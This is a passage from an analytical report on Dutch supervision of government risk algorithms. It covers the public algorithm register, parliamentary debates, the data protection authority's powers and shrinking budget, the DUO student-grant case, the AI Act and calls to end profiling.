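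Government bodies write their own entries and are responsible for keeping them up to date. Under the ministry's provisional principles of October 2022, an entry covers the algorithm's purpose, its expected consequences and whether its use is proportionate. Van Huffelen later said that entries should also state whether the agency had carried out a human rights test and a data protection impact assessment (the privacy risk review that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing). High-risk algorithms were the priority.

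On 28 March 2023 Rahimi of the VVD counted 109 algorithms in the register. Van Baarle had just put the number at 28, apparently counting only those among the 86 that ministries had submitted to the Court of Audit for its research. If so, two-thirds of the 86 were still missing from the register. The exchange is in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*.

Law enforcement and defence are exempt from full publication. Van Huffelen said on 25 January 2023 that the public would still see that an algorithm existed, but not all the details, because people might abuse them. The coordinating supervisor would always have access. This is close to what Buitenweg wanted in 2018, when she accepted secrecy on the condition that somebody else tested the algorithm. But Van Huffelen did not say that the AP would test the algorithms, only that it would have access to them.

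Bouchallikh remained uneasy because she felt that things often go wrong in law enforcement, though she admitted she could not yet substantiate this. In March, Leijten of the Socialist Party tabled a motion to end the exemption, and Van Huffelen advised the House against it. Van Baarle asked on what grounds some details would be published and others not, and whether this called for a guideline. Van Huffelen said the government would add something about this to its guidance for agencies.

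### The dispute over compulsory registration

Dassen of Volt, a pro-European party, had asked in an earlier motion for registration to be compulsory, and in October 2022 Van Huffelen promised to carry this out. News coverage of the January 2023 debate, such as PONT Data&Privacy's *Green Left wants mandatory participation in algorithm registry for governments* (2023), presented GroenLinks as leading the call for compulsory registration, but the verbatim record is less clear. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), Van Huffelen attributes the question about compulsory registration to Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66. Bouchallikh welcomed the register and objected to the exemption, but it was the human rights test that she insisted on making compulsory.

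Van Huffelen told everyone who asked that registration would become compulsory in 2024 at the earliest. She wanted to align the duty with the AI Act, and first had to decide which algorithms it would cover and what information agencies would have to supply. Two months later, Van Baarle and the Labour Party's Kathmann tried to hasten the duty with a motion to make registration of high-risk algorithms compulsory before the end of 2023, whatever happened in Brussels. Van Huffelen advised against that too, preferring to rely on voluntary cooperation for the time being. Van Baarle told her he was fed up with guides that obliged nobody to do anything.

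He had a point, because voluntary registration, like Middendorp's plan, relies on an agency to recognise its own model as risky. As late as March 2026, the AP told a new government it was concerned about the lack of progress on supervision, standards and registration, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). The AP had also found that organisations often describe AI systems as mere algorithms.

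### What an outsider could check

If the register had existed in 2017 and Toeslagen had entered its risk model, a journalist or a parent's lawyer would have learned that the model existed, that it selected applications for a manual check, and whether anyone had assessed its effect on privacy or human rights. This would have been valuable because few people outside the tax authority knew enough at the time to ask about the model. If the entry had listed the data the model used, it should also have revealed that the model used a citizenship indicator.

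But an outsider would have had to trust that Toeslagen's register entry was accurate. The tax authority gave the AP false answers in 2017, and the entry could just as easily have been wrong. A description also would not have shown how much weight each indicator carried, or how much the people selected differed from recipients as a whole. The ministry's analysts needed the underlying files to work that out.

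Toeslagen might also have withheld the indicators altogether. Its model fits two of Van Huffelen's examples: risk assessments by the tax authority, which she said belonged in the register, and "certain checks", whose details she said the government might keep secret.

In March 2023, Kathmann submitted a motion, co-signed by Van Baarle and Bouchallikh, which stated that a register does not give full insight into the algorithm itself. They asked the government to investigate whether teams of experts with complete, confidential access could help combat discriminatory algorithms. The idea resembled the committee that Buitenweg had suggested in 2018. Van Huffelen thought it was a very good idea to see whether this was possible and left the motion to the judgement of the House, which is how Dutch ministers usually indicate that the government does not object.

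## Whether the authority has the powers and money it needs

The AP has strong powers over any algorithm that processes personal data but very few over other algorithms. Its 2026 budget is about 60% of what it says it needs, and the government plans to cut that budget. So far, a lack of money and a habit of reacting to problems that others discover have limited the AP more than gaps in the law have.

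### What the AP can do

Under the GDPR, the AP can demand documents, enter premises and inspect the systems an organisation uses. It can order the organisation to change how it processes personal data, or to stop processing it. It can also impose fines, and has fined the tax authority twice. These powers cover ministries and municipalities as well as companies, and the AP can use them without waiting for a complaint.

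A model that selects citizens for checks nearly always uses personal data such as income, address or family situation, so the GDPR applies to most of the algorithms that worried Buitenweg. In a Tweede Kamer committee debate on 15 February 2023, a month after the algorithm supervisor was launched, State secretary Van Huffelen said that most high-risk algorithms use personal data, which already gave the AP a substantial role.

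The AP has power only where personal data are involved. It could not, for example, use the GDPR against a city that ranked buildings for fire inspections with a model containing nothing about the people inside. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights is responsible for equal-treatment law, but its judgments are not binding. The AP can still act against discrimination that involves personal data, as it did over the citizenship indicator at Toeslagen. In areas such as health care and finance, it has to work alongside other regulators and cannot tell them what to investigate.

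Government bodies do not need the AP's approval before they start using an algorithm. Van Huffelen confirmed this in the debate when Slootweg of the CDA asked about it. She said the AP would probably never get such a role, because it would then have to hand out a kind of quality mark.

The coordinating role did not change any of this. Van Huffelen told the committee that there was not yet a legal basis for supervising algorithms more broadly.

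### "A supervisor that does not supervise"

Van Baarle of DENK was glad that the supervisor existed but disappointed in its role, and called it a supervisor that does not supervise. He wanted inspectors who would walk into organisations and tell them to open their drawers and computers. Instead, he saw a body that would coordinate and hold many meetings. Slootweg thought it might be closer to a centre of expertise, and the Labour Party's Kathmann added that such centres usually have no real power.

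Bouchallikh of GroenLinks wanted the algorithm supervisor to have the strongest possible powers. She hoped the regulators would work well together, but asked what would happen if they did not, and how the government would guarantee that the algorithm supervisor had the final say. Kathmann also asked what the AP could do if another regulator refused to cooperate.

Van Huffelen answered that the AP had two roles. As a regulator under the GDPR, it could investigate algorithms and impose fines, and she cited its fine on the tax authority as proof that it did. Its other role was to develop common standards with fellow regulators. She expected the AI Act to add powers. In reply to Kathmann's question, she named no power to compel another regulator, but offered to give more detail in writing about how the cooperation would work.

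The fine was a good reply to anyone who thought the AP couldn't punish anyone, but Van Baarle had asked why inspection was not the supervisor's main daily task. The fine does little to answer that question, since the AP investigated Toeslagen only after a tip. The DCA does not inspect or punish anyone, so Van Baarle's description fits the DCA but is unfair to the AP as a whole.

Leijten of the Socialist Party understated the AP's powers when she said that it could not take an algorithm offline. It can do so if the algorithm processes personal data unlawfully. She was more accurate in saying that the AP had no general authority to judge whether an algorithm was safe or respected human rights. She suggested that the Court of Audit, which examines how the government spends public money, might be a more logical supervisor because it already looked inside algorithms.

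Five weeks later the GroenLinks senator Veldhoen criticised the law itself. Van Huffelen had written that existing rules, including the GDPR and the general principles of good administration, already provided a framework for algorithmic decisions. Veldhoen disagreed, according to the Senate's record of the debate, *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2023), arguing that hundreds of tax officials had worked with an unlawful fraud list, apparently without those principles alerting them to a problem.

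Veldhoen proposed that agencies state in every decision based on an algorithm that one was used, and that the person concerned have a right to understandable information about the algorithm's purpose, the data and their sources. If an agency failed to comply, the decision would no longer be valid. The duty would also apply when an official made the decision but looked at the case only because an algorithm had labelled the person a risk. The AP, which she had consulted, strongly supported the idea and told her that the more the law settles in advance, the less a regulator has to check afterwards.

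Veldhoen believed that such a law would have exposed the discrimination at Toeslagen much earlier. That seems plausible, because parents would have learned that software had selected them and what kinds of data it used, and so would have had grounds to complain. But an individual parent would still have struggled to show that the model treated non-Dutch applicants differently as a group.

The harshest criticism came from Amnesty International in November 2023. Its *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* ("Algorithm policy cannot prevent a new benefits scandal") called the supervisor a paper tiger with too little mandate and money. Amnesty wanted a separate authority that could investigate on its own initiative, issue binding decisions and restrict the use of harmful algorithms. It also opposed leaving the work to existing regulators, arguing that the AP, the National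 Ombudsman and the Institute for Human Rights had failed to respond adequately to the benefits scandal because they lacked powers, expertise or a grip on the algorithms in their field.

The complaint about powers is right for the Ombudsman and the Institute, whose findings are not binding. It is weaker for the AP, which already has most of the powers Amnesty asked for where personal data are involved. A new authority with the same powers would also need staff and a way to find bad algorithms before they do harm.

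### The budget

The coalition agreement of December 2021 set aside €1 million for algorithm supervision in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026. Van Huffelen told the committee in February 2023 that the AP had already hired a group of people with the money. She said it remained to be seen whether the money would be enough, especially once European law brought extra tasks.

The AP's total budget for 2026 is €59.9 million, so the algorithm money equals about 6% of it. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the government's budget plans of September 2026 reduce the total to €56.8 million in 2027 and €49.4 million in 2030. The cut for 2027 is €3.8 million smaller than the government had announced a year earlier, but in 2030 the AP would have about 18% less than in 2026, before accounting for inflation.

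The AP says it needs €100 million, though a regulator has an interest in a high estimate. The parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy also advised raising the budget to €100 million in 2024, but the committee may have relied on the AP's own figure. The government has not followed the advice, and its plan for 2030 provides less than half the recommended amount.

The AP received more than 13,500 complaints and tips about possible GDPR violations in 2025, 75% more than the year before (Van Trigt, 2026, *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's*). Monterie writes that the AP already has great difficulty handling privacy complaints on time, and that reports of data leaks take up a lot of its capacity.

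This matters for algorithms because complaints arrive whether or not the AP has time for them, while investigations it starts itself are easier to postpone. People complain about what they can see, such as a neighbour's camera, and seldom about a risk model they have never heard of, as Buitenweg argued in 2020. A regulator that spends most of its time on complaints will tend to miss such models.

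Proper testing is also slow. Leijten said that the Court of Audit tested about six algorithms a year and that this was an enormous job. At that pace, testing the 109 algorithms in the public register in early 2023 would have taken about 18 years. The AP would not need to test them all, but testing even just the riskiest would require a team of specialists.

### Who finds the faulty algorithms

In May 2022 the Court of Audit reported that it had tested nine government algorithms and that six had failed. One of the nine was the police's Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where crime and nuisance are more likely. Amnesty International noted that the Court could not rule out that the system was biased. In the February 2023 debate, Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 cited another of the Court's findings, that the police were collecting more data than the calculations required.

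The Court of Audit tested nine algorithms, too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole government. But the test showed that an outside body could choose algorithms itself, examine them and publish its findings without waiting for someone to be harmed. That is close to what Buitenweg had wanted since 2018. However, the Court of Audit cannot fine an agency or order it to stop. The AP can, but it had no comparable testing programme.

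The ministries had meanwhile checked their own algorithms for discrimination at the request of the House. Van Baarle asked Van Huffelen how many high-risk algorithms the government had, and she could not give a complete number. Leijten complained that each ministry used its own definition. Van Huffelen agreed to an independent check and chose the central government's audit service to do it, which had already done similar work at the Ministry of Social Affairs.

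Van Baarle objected that this service had audited the tax authority for years without noticing what was happening to parents. Leijten worried that it also advised on building systems it later had to audit. Van Huffelen then let committee members propose someone else. A month after the launch of an algorithm supervisor, parliament and government were still discussing who should check the government's algorithms.

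The table shows six of the cases Amnesty International listed in its 2023 briefing, with the person or organisation that exposed the problem or publicly criticised the system.

| System | Who raised the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare fraud model, Nissewaard | TNO, a research institute | The municipality stopped using it in 2021 |
| Welfare fraud model, Rotterdam | The city's audit office | The city removed data that could lead to discrimination, and ended the project in 2023 |
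| Welfare "fraud scorecard", five municipalities in Utrecht | The association of municipalities in 2020, then the broadcaster NOS in 2022 | Use ended in mid-2022; the AP asked for an explanation in May 2023 |
| Visa applications, foreign ministry | The newspaper NRC, April 2023 | The AP asked the minister for an explanation within about a week |
| Prediction of violent behaviour, police | The news site Follow the Money, August 2023 | The police stopped using it within days |
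| Student grant checks, DUO | Journalists, June 2023 | The minister stopped the algorithm; the AP investigated |

Amnesty did not credit the AP with discovering any of these. Amnesty's list is a selection, and a regulator may settle other cases without publicity. Still, the visa case suggests that the AP could move quickly once a newspaper had investigated. The AP was much slower in the scorecard case, asking for an explanation three years after the association had told municipalities to stop.

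### DUO

The case of DUO, the agency that pays student grants, is the clearest test because it came after the benefits scandal had made the problem widely known. Students who live away from home receive a larger grant, and some claim it while still living with their parents. From 2012 DUO decided whom to check using an algorithm that scored students by type of education, age and the distance between their address and their parents' home.

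None of these criteria mentions origin, but a joint investigation by the Hoger Onderwijs Persbureau, Investico, NOSop3 and *Trouw* found that the checks fell mainly on students with a migration background. *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026), an article in Advalvas, the newspaper of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, retells the story. In June 2023 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, halted the algorithm because of signs of possible indirect discrimination and commissioned independent research.

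The AP then examined DUO's data processing and concluded in November 2024 that the selection had been discriminatory and therefore unlawful. The cabinet had already conceded this in March, when it apologised to the students, and it later repaid fines and offered compensation.

DUO used the algorithm for eleven years, and for the last five the GDPR gave the AP all the powers it needed. The AP also investigated a very similar problem at Toeslagen in that period. If it had then asked other agencies how they selected people for fraud checks, it could have found DUO's method without any new law.

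### What the AI Act adds

In 2023 Van Huffelen repeatedly referred her critics to the AI Act, then still under negotiation. Van Baarle complained that everyone was waiting for it to solve everything. The law has since come into effect in stages. Its bans on a small number of practices, including some forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission began enforcing the Act and new transparency requirements took effect, according to *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026).

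The most important duty for government bodies has not yet taken effect. Monterie (2026) reported in *AP waarschuwt* that from December 2027 certain organisations must carry out a test before they use a high-risk AI system, and that the AP has urged them to start preparing. The test assesses the system's effects on fundamental rights, and it applies mainly to public bodies. Bouchallikh pressed for a compulsory human rights test in the February 2023 debate, almost five years before this one takes effect.

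The AI Act will also leave a gap, because it does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. DUO's scoring was simple enough that it would probably have fallen outside the law, although it did harm. The AP will have to keep relying on the GDPR for such algorithms.

Each EU country must appoint its own supervisors and give them powers to enforce the AI Act. In 2023 the AP and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure proposed how to divide the coordinating work. In September 2026 Monterie still described coordinating AI supervision as a heavy extra task that awaited the AP, with a particular responsibility for preventing banned practices. The AP has coordinated work on algorithms since 2023, so the extra part must be the AI Act. The wording suggests that the Dutch arrangements were still unfinished, as the AP had complained to the new government in March. If so, the extra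 work would arrive just as the AP's budget falls.

### Should the government profile people at all?

The AP accepts automated risk selection under conditions. According to Drimble's *Niet AI, maar de mens moet fraudesignalen verwerken, vindt de privacywaakhond* (2026), it wants a person always to assess fraud signals before an algorithm does. At Toeslagen the algorithm came first. Putting a person first would at least make someone responsible for the choice, but it would not remove prejudice, since tax officials themselves searched the records for everyone with Ghanaian nationality.

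An agency cannot tell whether its model disadvantages people of a certain origin unless it knows which people have that origin, yet the GDPR normally forbids the use of data on ethnic origin, religion or health. Monterie (2026) reported in September, in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*, that the AP had told the finance ministry that the tax authority may use such data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination. The DUO case shows why this is useful, because nobody could have found the bias there by reading the list of criteria.

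The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission that the government set up in 2022 after the benefits scandal, wants to go much further. In *Principes voor profilering* ("Principles for profiling"), published on 7 May 2026, it called on the government to halt its existing data-driven profiling. The commission argued that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce a forbidden distinction. It preferred random samples or checking everyone. According to Advalvas, these methods are easier to explain, less likely to discriminate, and less likely to leave the government paying large sums in compensation later.

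If a model predicts errors, replacing it with random checks will find fewer of them for the same amount of work, and checking everyone takes far more staff. But the government would first have to show that its models work. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reported in June that there was strikingly little evidence that risk profiling algorithms are effective. Amnesty wanted a legal ban, and wanted agencies to stop using the systems until it was in place.

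The commission said that if the government continued profiling, it must prove beforehand that the profiling is necessary, proportionate and effective, and that it does not discriminate directly or indirectly. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use profiling. Today the AP has to discover an unlawful model and show what is wrong with it, which is difficult for a regulator with a shrinking budget.

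The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme repeated its call to stop profiling in its final report of 8 June. Two days later, Beckerman (2026) asked the government in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* to carry out the recommendations, arguing that existing limits on profiling are often too weak in practice. The responsible minister said the cabinet would address the profiling report in its response to the final report.

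DUO is working on a new system to find students who misuse the grant. The education minister, Rianne Letschert, has promised an independent check before DUO uses it.
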